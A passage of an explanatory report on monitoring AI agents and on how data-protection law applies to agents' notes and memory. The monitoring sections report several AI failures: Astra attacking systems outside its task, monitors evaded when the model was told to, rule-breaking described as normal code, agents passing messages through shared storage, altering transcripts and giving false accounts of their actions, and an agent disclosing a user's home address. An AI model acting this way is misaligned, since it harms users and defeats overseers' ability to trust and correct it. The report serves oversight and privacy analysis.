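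OpenAI told the model to misbehave in these tests, so they measure Astra's ability to misbehave, not its tendency to. OpenAI released Astra because other tests suggested that it respects limits better than its predecessor. OpenAI says it won't accept a further decline in monitoring beyond a certain limit without new ways to show that a model's good behaviour carries over to new situations.

### Tests by outsiders

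OpenAI built the monitor, chose most of the tests and graded the results. The system card also includes work by outside organisations, some of it less favourable. In OpenAI's own test, Astra never tried to break into a decoy system placed near a difficult cybersecurity task, whereas GPT-5.6 Sol had tried in 56 percent of runs. In a different simulation run by the UK government's AI Security Institute, Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it did so in 2 of 500.

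The two tests don't contradict each other, since they present the model with different situations, but a reader who saw only the first would get a more favorable impression. The institute's result is also useful in practice, because an explicit limit prevented nearly all of the attacks.

Apollo Research, which had three days for its tests, found that Astra recognised in up to half of the samples that it was being evaluated. It therefore treats the low rates of misbehaviour it found as weak evidence in either direction. Both organisations tested the model's behaviour. An independent test of the monitor, with known harmful trajectories mixed into ordinary ones, would address the question that OpenAI's July replay left open.

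### What an agent's notes can prove

Agents that work for days leave notes for later sessions. These notes are useful to an overseer because they are readable and much shorter than the full record, and they may explain why an agent did something. For example, a log might show that an agent opened 40 contracts, and the agent's notes might explain that it was "looking for clients whose contracts end in March."

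An agent writes notes so that it or another agent can continue the work, and it leaves out whatever doesn't serve that purpose. If an agent fixes database access by using another employee's key, its note might read only "database access fixed, continue with import". That is enough for the next agent, but an overseer would want to know about the key.

The wording of a model's reasoning can mislead even if nothing is missing. When OpenAI gave models programming tasks that they could complete only by breaking a rule, Astra often described the workaround in its reasoning as a normal way to organise the code. GPT-5.6 Sol more often wrote that it was getting around the rule. OpenAI doesn't consider this proof of deliberate concealment, but a reviewer who skims the reasoning for admissions would still miss rule-breaking described this way. The same could happen with a model's notes.

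Notes for other agents can also be hard to read. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, a guide for developers, warns that messages between agents may contain errors in grammar or spacing. It suggests telling the model that a person may read them. The guide also strongly recommends checking the instruction files a model can open, because Astra is more sensitive to their contents.

An overseer should check an agent's notes against other records, such as the harness's record of a test run, because an agent's description may sound sincere and still be false. Muse, for example, gave a wrong account of how it got Aten's messages.

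Notes also complicate the idea of a trajectory because they carry over between sessions. In the memory-poisoning experiments, a false address that an agent saved in one session caused harm in a later one. To find the cause, a monitor has to trace the entry back to the session in which the agent wrote it.

Monitoring matters more as agents begin to work continuously, without a clear start or end. At the end of September, OpenAI added a section to Astra's system card on dots, always-on agents that handle recurring work through email, Slack and text messages. OpenAI gave them a series of related tasks in which the limits changed from one task to the next, often without being explicitly announced. The monitor flagged moderate violations in 8.6 percent of samples when there were five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7 percent when there were ten. The longer series gave the agents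 more opportunities to confuse one task with another. Some violations involved carrying information from one task into an unrelated one, but none were severe.

### Shared storage and logs

*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), a report on the Hugging Face break-in by the outside research group METR, found that about 1,200 agents that should have worked in isolation had shared more than 70,000 messages and files. About 7 percent of the transcripts METR evaluated contained small alterations by the agents.

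Agents can communicate through any place where one can write and another can read, such as a shared folder, a common store of software or a project's notes, even if it was intended for something else. Monitoring each agent's conversation is not enough, because one agent's monitor may see only an ordinary file operation when the message is written, and the other's may see only ordinary data when it is read. OpenAI also has to monitor the storage, and give separate storage to agents that have no reason to share.

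Logs need protection from the agents they describe. If an agent can edit the folder that holds its transcript, the transcript is no better as evidence than the agent's notes. It is safer for the harness to send each entry to a separate service as the action happens. That service should accept new entries but not allow changes to old ones, and the agent should have no credentials for it. An investigator can then compare the service's copy with the one in the folder, and any difference is a reason to look more closely.

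Like Cowork's transcripts, a log of an agent's requests may not show what a script did after it started, even if the log is protected. Independently recording file changes and network connections would capture much of that missing activity.

### The monitor needs the private files too

If an agent opens a medical letter, a monitor that judges the whole trajectory has to process the letter too, so that it can tell whether text the agent later put in an email came from it. Better monitoring therefore means that another system handles the same private data, and in some cases that a person reads it.

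In the example with 10,000 sessions, false alarms lead reviewers to open about 100 sessions in which nothing harmful happened. The people whose contracts, messages or health details are in those sessions lose some privacy, and most will never hear about it. Reducing false alarms therefore protects privacy and saves reviewers' time.

OpenAI says its monitoring of Astra respects its agreements not to retain some customers' data. As a result, it can't always explain in detail why it paused or ended a conversation. A customer may learn that the monitor flagged a possible serious problem, but not which file or action triggered the alert. Customers who want to investigate would have to keep their own records, which many employers that used Claude Cowork didn't have. Enterprise customers can have alerts sent to their own security teams.

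Keeping less data also limits what the monitor can judge. Developers can send requests with no lasting link to earlier ones. OpenAI still monitors these requests, but it can't join them into a trajectory and assess them together. It also can't pause the conversation automatically.

Safety research is another reason to keep records. OpenAI could run its simulation only because it still had the conversations and working files from more than 54,000 of its own staff's tasks. The results are useful, but applying the same method to customers' work would require keeping many private files in case they proved useful later, which is much harder to justify.

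Some compromises reduce the intrusion while keeping the monitor. Automated stages can examine everything and pass only suspicious cases to a person. The reviewer can start with the few steps that caused the alarm and open the rest only if necessary. The company can delete the extra copy soon after a reviewer dismisses an alarm, but keep a short record that the review took place. None of this helps if the automated stages pass too many cases to a person.

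### A narrower view at Anthropic

The classifier in Claude Code's auto mode receives much less information than OpenAI's trajectory monitor, since it isn't given the files Claude opens during a task. Anthropic designed it this way to keep planted text away from it, but this also helps privacy because most private text in the project never reaches the classifier. It also decides before an action runs, whereas OpenAI's monitor may flag an action only after it has caused damage.

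The disadvantage is that the classifier can't assess content it doesn't receive. In the market report example, its input would include the user's plan to publish the folder and the request to keep the clients' names out, but not the names in the tables. OpenAI's monitor could detect those names.

The monitor OpenAI introduced in July does a different job from Anthropic's classifier, whose closest OpenAI equivalent is Codex's Auto-review. A company could reasonably use both kinds of system, with a narrow check before risky actions and a broad one over the whole session. Anthropic published how often its classifier missed real cases in which Claude had gone too far, but OpenAI gave no comparable figure for its monitor.

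### File access in OpenAI's safety framework

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* documents how the company meets its obligations under a California law and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. It covers the risks of cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, loss of control over a model, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Neither these risk categories nor their risk levels mention file access or memory between sessions.

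This is because the framework concerns disasters. Its definition of severe harm includes a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. An agent that deletes a department's files or reads an employee's messages doesn't cause harm on that scale, but this is the kind of harm most users of these products are likely to encounter.

The part on loss of control comes closest. The second of its three levels describes a model that matches an expert on long, complex tasks and can "reliably evade detection", including by monitors that read its reasoning. Astra doesn't seem to fit that description fully, since a specialised monitor with access to the whole trajectory caught nearly all of its attempts at sabotage. But Astra evaded some other monitors when told to, and OpenAI calls most of these levels exploratory, so it is hard to say where the threshold is.

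File access and memory could still matter for the larger dangers. An agent that finds a key in a settings file can reach systems its user never mentioned, and one that leaves notes can continue a plan after a session ends. A framework could specify, for each level of risk, which files a model may open, who can read its notes and where the logs are. Companies already have to make these decisions when they deploy an agent, and stating them in the framework would let outsiders check whether companies follow them.

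## What data-protection law asks of agents that read files and keep notes

In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers an agent that reads somebody's medical letter, a case for which OpenAI's framework for catastrophic risks has no category. The GDPR has applied since May 2018 and governs most handling of information about identifiable people, including by software. Its drafters weren't thinking of agents, and some of its rules are awkward to apply to them.

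Suppose Marta, who lives in Lisbon, connects an agent to her Documents folder and asks it to find a train receipt. The folder also contains a hospital letter that her friend Jonas sent her because he wanted help understanding it. The agent opens the letter during its search and saves the note "Jonas has multiple sclerosis, suggest restaurants without stairs." Marta may be glad of the note the next time she plans a dinner, but Jonas doesn't know it exists.

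The letter and the note are personal data under Article 4 of the GDPR, and opening, copying or storing them counts as processing.

### Who is responsible for the note

Most duties under the GDPR fall on the controller, which Article 4(7) defines as whoever determines the purposes and means of processing personal data. A processor handles data on a controller's behalf and has fewer duties. An AI agent can't be a controller or a processor, because both must be people or organisations. The UK's data-protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office, made the same point in a January 2026 report: "AI agency does not mean the removal of human, and therefore organisational, responsibility" (quoted by the law firm Lewis Silkin, 2026).

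Article 2(2)(c) exempts people who process data for purely personal or household activities, which clearly covers Marta's search for a receipt among her own papers. Without that exemption, she would probably be a controller, because she chose the folder and the task.

The EU's Court of Justice reads this exemption narrowly. In *Lindqvist* (2003), decided under the law that preceded the GDPR, a Swedish church volunteer wrote on her home page that a colleague had injured her foot and was working half-time. The court held that this was health data and the exemption didn't cover publishing it to anyone with an internet connection. In *Ryneš* (2014), it refused the exemption to a man whose home security camera also filmed the street. If Marta's agent posted about Jonas's illness on a public page, Marta could lose the exemption too.

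The exemption covers Marta but not the company behind the agent. According to Recital 18 of the GDPR, the regulation still applies to controllers and processors that provide the means for personal activities. Recitals aren't binding in themselves, but courts use them to interpret the articles.

The company could argue that it is only Marta's processor, since she decides what the agent opens. This is plausible for the search, but much less so for the note if the company designed the memory feature and decides what it saves, how long the text stays on its servers and whether to train on it. OpenAI draws a similar line in its European privacy policy, which excludes content it processes "on behalf of customers of our business offerings". For personal accounts, the policy describes OpenAI's own uses of the data. Jonas's claims are therefore probably against the provider, because his friend is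 exempt.

If Marta were a claims handler at an insurance company and the letter came from a customer, the exemption wouldn't apply. Her employer would be the controller, and Article 28 would require it to have a contract with the provider limiting what the provider does with the data.

### What the provider may do with an illness

Under Article 6, a controller needs a legal basis for any processing. The provider's contract with Marta doesn't supply one for Jonas's data, because Article 6(1)(b) covers only contracts with the person the data is about. The provider would probably rely on Article 6(1)(f), which permits processing for a legitimate interest unless the person's own interests outweigh it.

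For health data, that isn't enough. Article 9(1) prohibits processing it unless an exception in Article 9(2) applies, such as the person's explicit consent. Jonas sent the letter to a friend and has consented to nothing else, and Marta can't consent for him. This is a weakness in settings that ask the user whether an assistant may remember sensitive topics, such as the one in the Claude app, because a user can consent to the storage of her own diagnosis but not someone else's.

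A provider might reply that it can't know what is in a folder before the agent opens it. The Court of Justice gave this argument some support in *GC and Others* (2019), a case about Google's search results. It accepted that a search engine can't check every page in advance, and applied the prohibition mainly when someone asks for a link to be removed. But in *Meta Platforms* (2023), it held that if a company collects a set of data as a whole and can't separate the items, a single sensitive item brings the whole set under Article 9.

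The 2019 reasoning seems to fit an agent that opens the letter, finds no receipt and moves on. It fits the note poorly because the agent chose to record the illness, so the provider can hardly claim that the information passed through unnoticed. A provider could reduce the problem by filtering health information about third parties out of saved notes, though the filter would miss some.

Three principles in Article 5 also apply:

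- **Purpose limitation**, Article 5(1)(b): a controller must collect data for specific purposes and not use it in ways incompatible with them. Finding a receipt doesn't explain a note about restaurants. A provider could define the purpose as "being a helpful assistant", but that covers almost anything.
- **Data minimisation**, Article 5(1)(c): the data must be limited to what the purpose requires. An agent could check file names and dates first, and open only the files that might be receipts.
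- **Storage limitation**, Article 5(1)(e): a controller may keep data in identifiable form only as long as the purpose requires. The agent no longer needs the letter once Marta has her receipt, while the restaurant note has no natural end.

Forgetting too much also has drawbacks. In *With AI Agents, 'Memory' Raises Policy and Privacy Questions*, Frazier and Joseph (2025) imagine a user who once told an agent to forget a peanut allergy and later asks it to order lunch. They also point out that asking the user about each fact would be so tedious that many people would give up and share everything. Both are good arguments for letting an agent remember things about its user. They are weaker arguments for remembering things about Jonas, who gains at most a convenient restaurant and could tell Marta what he needs.

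The example is plausible. According to Infobae's *Cuál es la diferencia entre los asistentes ChatGPT, IA Dots de OpenAI* (2026), *Wired* reported on 3 October that Meta's agent Muse automatically builds a page for each person in a user's life, including relatives, partners and colleagues. The pages include the history of the relationship, things in common and dates such as birthdays. *Wired* based its report on internal instructions that the researcher Karan Joshi had extracted. A European version of Muse with this feature would raise all the questions in this section.

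### What Jonas can demand

Article 15 gives Jonas the right to find out whether a controller has data about him and to get a copy. Article 12(3) normally gives the controller one month to respond. If the note is wrong, perhaps because the letter mentioned multiple sclerosis only as a possibility, Article 16 gives him the right to have it corrected.

Article 17 gives Jonas a right to erasure in several cases, including when the controller no longer needs the data or has processed it unlawfully. If no exception in Article 9 covers the note, he has a strong claim. Article 19 then requires the controller to report the erasure to anyone it passed the data to, unless this is impossible or takes disproportionate effort.

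In practice, Jonas can ask only if he knows there is something to ask about. Article 14 requires controllers to inform people whose data they got from someone else, but it has an exception for disproportionate effort. A provider with hundreds of millions of users would certainly invoke that exception.

The provider also has to find the note about Jonas, which is stored in Marta's account under a first name, next to everything else she has told the agent. If the provider can't identify Jonas in its records, Article 11 exempts it from most of these requests until he supplies more information, such as Marta's account and the date of the letter. Even then, searching her account intrudes on Marta, and under Article 15(4) the right to a copy must not harm the rights of others. The simplest solution is for Jonas to ask Marta to delete the note. He doesn't need a legal right to do that, but Marta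 has to know where all the copies are.

### After Marta withdraws access

Suppose Jonas does ask, and Marta disconnects the folder. This only stops the agent from opening the letter again. OpenAI says, for example, that disconnecting an app from ChatGPT prevents future access but doesn't delete past conversations that used the app's content.

The table lists the copies that could remain if Marta used an assistant like ChatGPT.

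| Copy | How Marta can remove it |
|---|---|
| The conversation in which the agent quoted the letter | Delete the conversation |
| The note in the agent's memory | Delete the memory entry separately |
| The letter, if the service saved it as a file | Delete it from the file library |
| A search index of the connected folder or account | Depends on the provider |
| Provider's logs and backups | Wait for them to expire |
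| A copy the provider has already separated from her account for training | She probably can't |
| The original, a transcript or a summary on her own disk | Delete each one, and any backup of the disk |
| An email in which the agent mentioned the illness | Ask the recipient |

To answer questions quickly, a service may copy the text of a whole account into a search index in advance, and this copy is easy to overlook. According to an OpenAI help page quoted by Digital Applied (2026), a marketing agency, ChatGPT "may create an indexed copy" of content from a connected Google app. The provider may then hold text from emails that no one has asked the agent about.

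Local copies also cause confusion. OpenAI's *Data retention in the ChatGPT macOS app* explains that deleting a chat leaves the original of an attached file on the Mac. Most people would want to keep the original, but someone who deletes the chat to get rid of Jonas's letter still has it in Documents, where the next agent can find it.

Nobody can take back information that an agent has already passed on. KSL reported on Matt Robb, a content creator in Toronto, who let the agent Muse sell a keyboard for him on Facebook Marketplace. Without Robb's knowledge, Muse agreed to a sale, gave the buyer Robb's home address and, when the buyer arrived late at night, messaged "Yep, I'm here!" from Robb's account. Robb had put the address in a template for replies and given Muse an "always allow" permission. He later disconnected Muse from most of his apps, but the buyer still had his address.

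### What the companies promise

The three companies' rules for personal accounts differ in ways that would matter to Marta and Jonas. In the table below, the training settings and Anthropic's retention periods come from Scripps News' *Rogue AI agents leaked ChatGPT users' images*, and most of the second column comes from OpenAI's *Chat and file retention in ChatGPT*.

| | Anthropic (Claude) | OpenAI (ChatGPT) | Meta (Muse) |
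|---|---|---|---|
| Training on personal accounts | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out | Yes, unless the user opts out |
| Retention of chats | Five years for new chats, or 30 days after opting out of training | Until the user deletes them, then up to 30 days | User can delete the message history |
| File contents | Files from cloud Cowork sessions stay in the account, with no default limit | Files saved to the library stay when the user deletes the chat | On the user's virtual machine in Meta's cloud |
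| Memories | Separate from chats, so the user has to delete them separately | Also separate, with logs of deleted memories kept for up to 30 days | User can tell Muse to forget specific things |
| Business customers | API customers can agree on zero retention | No training by default, and zero retention for eligible API customers | Muse is a personal agent |

Opting out of training at OpenAI applies only to later conversations, whereas Meta says opting out also covers previous interactions with Muse. Meta's rule is better for a user who discovers the setting late, though it can't undo past training.

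The retention periods seem generous to users, who want their old chats, but they were not designed for people like Jonas. OpenAI keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it, so if Marta forgets about it, Jonas's diagnosis could stay there for decades. The GDPR's storage limitation principle applies whether or not the account holder deletes the chat.

Each promise of deletion also has exceptions. OpenAI may keep a deleted chat longer for security or legal reasons, or if it has already "de-identified" the chat and separated it from the account. OpenAI also lets authorised staff and contractors read content to investigate abuse, help a user, handle legal matters or, unless the user has opted out, improve its models. In 2025, Anthropic's consumer policy let it keep chats for up to two years if they were flagged for breaking its rules. Meta can still access the data on each user's virtual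 machine, according to Infobae.

The exception for de-identified data deserves more suspicion than it usually gets. In autumn 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own agents had taken 53 images that users had uploaded to ChatGPT and posted them on image-hosting sites as unlisted links. Scripps News reported that the images came from training data that OpenAI says it had stripped of names, contact details and metadata. OpenAI wouldn't say whether any of them showed real people. Removing a photo's metadata leaves any face in it visible, and a hospital letter without a name may still identify a patient to anyone who knows the town and the diagnosis.

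Under the GDPR, data counts as anonymous only when it can no longer reasonably be traced to a person. Until then, the person it's about keeps their rights over it. In December 2024, the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, applied similar reasoning to AI models. It concluded that a model trained on personal data isn't automatically anonymous, so regulators have to decide case by case.

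### OpenAI's dots

Rules written for chats are harder to apply to agents that work continuously, such as the dots that OpenAI launched on 29 September 2026. According to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026), each dot has its own computer and works across the apps the user connects. Users set goals and can write "Custom Rules", and a separate check runs before a dot acts.

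OpenAI presented dots as a more private alternative to Muse. At the launch event, its chief executive, Sam Altman, demonstrated a limit on how much a dot may spend. Such controls usefully restrict what a dot does but do little to limit what it remembers. Users can stop dots and ChatGPT from sharing memory, but KSL notes that this doesn't automatically delete information the agent has already received. Marta would therefore have to check two places for the note about Jonas.

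Infobae reports that companies can get stronger terms for dots, including an option for OpenAI to store none of their information on its servers. It's hard to see how this works for an agent that has to remember its goals from day to day, unless the customer stores the notes. OpenAI's zero-retention arrangements elsewhere similarly keep content on infrastructure the customer controls, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI previews privacy-focused system for detecting AI misuse* (2026).

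Even under zero data retention, OpenAI may keep images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material so that staff can review and report them. This exception is sensible, but a company that promises its own customers that no copy ever remains should know about it. In August, OpenAI previewed a system that looks for other misuse across several requests. It analyses the content automatically and sends OpenAI only a signal about the type of activity. The customer can investigate the alert in its own records and decide what to share.

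Not every business product has such terms. Slack's *ChatGPT Agents* lists a minimum retention period of 90 days for OpenAI's workspace agents, which employees can use in Slack. Administrators can choose a longer period. Deleted conversations disappear within 30 days unless the law requires otherwise.

### When a court stops deletion

In 2025, one legal exception affected most ChatGPT users. The *New York Times* had sued OpenAI for copyright infringement and argued that deleted conversations might contain evidence. On 13 May 2025, Magistrate Judge Ona Wang in New York ordered OpenAI to preserve all output logs that it would otherwise have deleted, even if a user had requested deletion or a privacy law required it.

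If Marta had deleted her conversation about the letter on 1 June, OpenAI would normally have removed it by the start of July. The order required OpenAI to keep it, even though neither Marta nor Jonas was involved in the lawsuit. The duty to preserve new data ended on 26 September 2025, but OpenAI still had to keep the data it had already preserved.

OpenAI said the order exempted its Enterprise and Edu customers, as well as API customers with zero retention. For the zero-retention customers there was nothing to preserve, which is a strong practical argument for not storing data. When a company does store data, an order like this can prevent it from keeping a promise to delete that data within 30 days.

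Such an order may conflict with the GDPR. Article 17(3)(b) lets a controller refuse erasure when a legal obligation requires it to keep the data, but only an obligation under EU or member-state law, so an order from New York doesn't count. Article 17(3)(e) is more promising for OpenAI because it covers data necessary for legal claims. But a newspaper's copyright claim may not make it necessary to keep a Lisbon resident's chat about her friend's illness. OpenAI faced a conflict, since ignoring the court could have brought penalties in the United States.

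Users also need to hear about such changes. An older version of OpenAI's *How is data retained in the macOS app?* warned that "recent legal developments" might affect retention for certain services and referred readers to a blog post. Someone who had just deleted a chat would have had no reason to look there.

### OpenClaw, with no provider in control

All of this assumes that a company runs the agent, but people install OpenClaw, a free, open-source agent, on their own computers, where it keeps its memory in ordinary text files. Simmons & Simmons' *Moltbook & OpenClaw*, a briefing for legal teams, explains that it can read and write files, control browsers and connect to messaging apps. It uses a language model that runs either on another company's service or on the user's own machine.

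If Marta ran OpenClaw with a local model, the note about Jonas would never leave her computer, so no company could train on it and no court could order a provider to preserve it. With a cloud model, both the letter and the note would still go to the model's provider.

But plain files are easy to steal. Infostealers are malicious programs that search a computer for passwords, keys and other valuable files and send them to a criminal. In February 2026, the security company Hudson Rock reported that an infostealer had taken a user's OpenClaw files, including the configuration with its access token, cryptographic keys and memory files. The program apparently hadn't been looking for OpenClaw and had collected anything with a promising name. A thief who gets such files can read the notes about the user's life and may also be able to get into the accounts they describe.

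This report covered only one infection, so we can't infer from it how common such thefts are. But the danger is plausible, because ordinary malware can easily copy a text file. ThaiCERT's *OpenClaw*, advice from Thailand's computer emergency team, recommends running agents in a sandbox, keeping them away from sensitive data and using anti-malware software that can detect infostealers promptly.

On 12 February 2026, the Dutch data-protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, warned against OpenClaw and similar open-source agents. It cited major risks of data breaches, account takeovers and unauthorised remote access, according to the trade publication PPC Land. Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenClaw Exposes the Real Cybersecurity Risks of Agentic AI* reports that the authority advised people not to use such systems on computers with sensitive or confidential data. Followed strictly, this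 advice rules out nearly every computer that people use in daily life, and so most of what makes a personal agent useful.

Who is responsible if a thief takes the note about Jonas? There are three candidates, besides the thief.

Marta installed the program and chose what it could read, but the GDPR's household exemption probably still covers her. If so, Jonas has no claim against her under the GDPR, though he might have one under national privacy or negligence law.

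The GDPR puts its duties on those who process data. The developers wrote and published the software but never handled the data, so those duties don't apply to them. Recital 78 only encourages software makers to take data protection into account.

The model's provider, if there is one, is responsible for the copies it received. It has no control over a file on Marta's disk.

Jonas could suffer a serious loss of privacy and have nobody to hold responsible under the GDPR except the criminal. But an employer that uses OpenClaw for work is the controller, so it must secure the data (Article 32) and notify the regulator within 72 hours of discovering a breach, unless the breach is unlikely to put anyone at risk (Article 33). Blaming an employee for installing OpenClaw would be a weak defence if the company had no rule against it.

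### What regulators have said, and what binds anyone

The fullest treatment of agents by a data-protection regulator in early 2026 was the January report on agentic AI from the UK's Information Commissioner's Office (ICO). The risks it lists closely match Marta's case: purposes set too broadly so that an agent can do open-ended tasks, processing beyond what the task needs, and the unintended use or inference of sensitive data. The ICO also expects that deciding who is controller and who is processor will be harder when several companies supply parts of one agent.

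The ICO's most useful conclusion is that a system's design affects how the law applies to it. It gives the example of an agent connected to databases it doesn't need for its tasks. A developer can avoid that legal problem by leaving out the connection. The ICO also sees opportunities, such as agents that manage their users' privacy. An agent could in principle send Jonas's access requests for him, though it would need to know a lot about him.

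None of this creates new duties. According to Inside Privacy, the report expressly says it isn't guidance. The ICO plans to update its guidance on automated decisions and profiling, with consultations starting in 2026.

| Source | Is it binding? |
|---|---|
| GDPR articles and rulings of the EU's Court of Justice | Yes, across the EU |
| An order or fine from a national regulator | Yes, for the organisation that receives it, which can appeal |
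| Guidelines and opinions of the European Data Protection Board | Not on courts or companies, though regulators usually follow them |
| The Dutch warning about OpenClaw, February 2026 | No |
| The ICO's report on agentic AI, January 2026 | No, and it concerns UK law |

A company would still be unwise to ignore the Dutch warning, because if it deployed OpenClaw on a computer that held customer records and then had a data breach, it could hardly claim that the risk was unknown. Regulators can suspend data processing and, for violations of the basic principles, impose fines of up to €20 million or 4 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

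### On the user's machine or the provider's servers

The case for storing notes locally is that users can verify little about what a provider does. Marta can open a text file, read what is in it about Jonas and delete it. She can't check whether a company has removed an entry from its logs, backups and training data, and the 2025 order shows that even an honest company may be unable to keep a promise to delete data. Local files also make it easy to change agents. Frazier and Joseph warn that users may feel unable to leave a company if memories can't be moved to another one. Article 20 of the GDPR gives people a right to transfer data they have provided, but it is doubtful whether this includes an agent's conclusions about them.

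The case for storing notes with a provider is that most people are bad at security. A large company can encrypt its storage, install updates promptly and employ people to watch for intruders, while Marta may have an old laptop and no backup. Jonas can also ask a provider for access or erasure and complain to a regulator that can fine the company, but he has neither option against a friend who keeps notes in a text file and is exempt from the law.

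However, a central store is a much bigger target. An infostealer on Marta's laptop gets her notes, whereas a breach at a provider could expose those of millions of people. Jonas needs his rights against the provider largely because it has his data, so it seems better for him if the provider never has a copy than if he has an excellent way to get it deleted.

Private users who keep their computers reasonably secure seem better off storing notes locally and limiting the agent to a narrow folder, ideally with a model that also runs locally. An employer is usually better off with managed storage, because it has to answer access requests, investigate breaches and prove what it did, and because it can negotiate a short retention period.

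If only the customer held the encryption key, the provider could store and back up the notes but couldn't read them on its own. OpenAI is developing such an option for API customers, and Meta has promised one for Muse. Marta would get professional storage without having to trust the provider's staff. But if Jonas asked the provider what it knew about him, it could truthfully answer that it had no way to check the notes.
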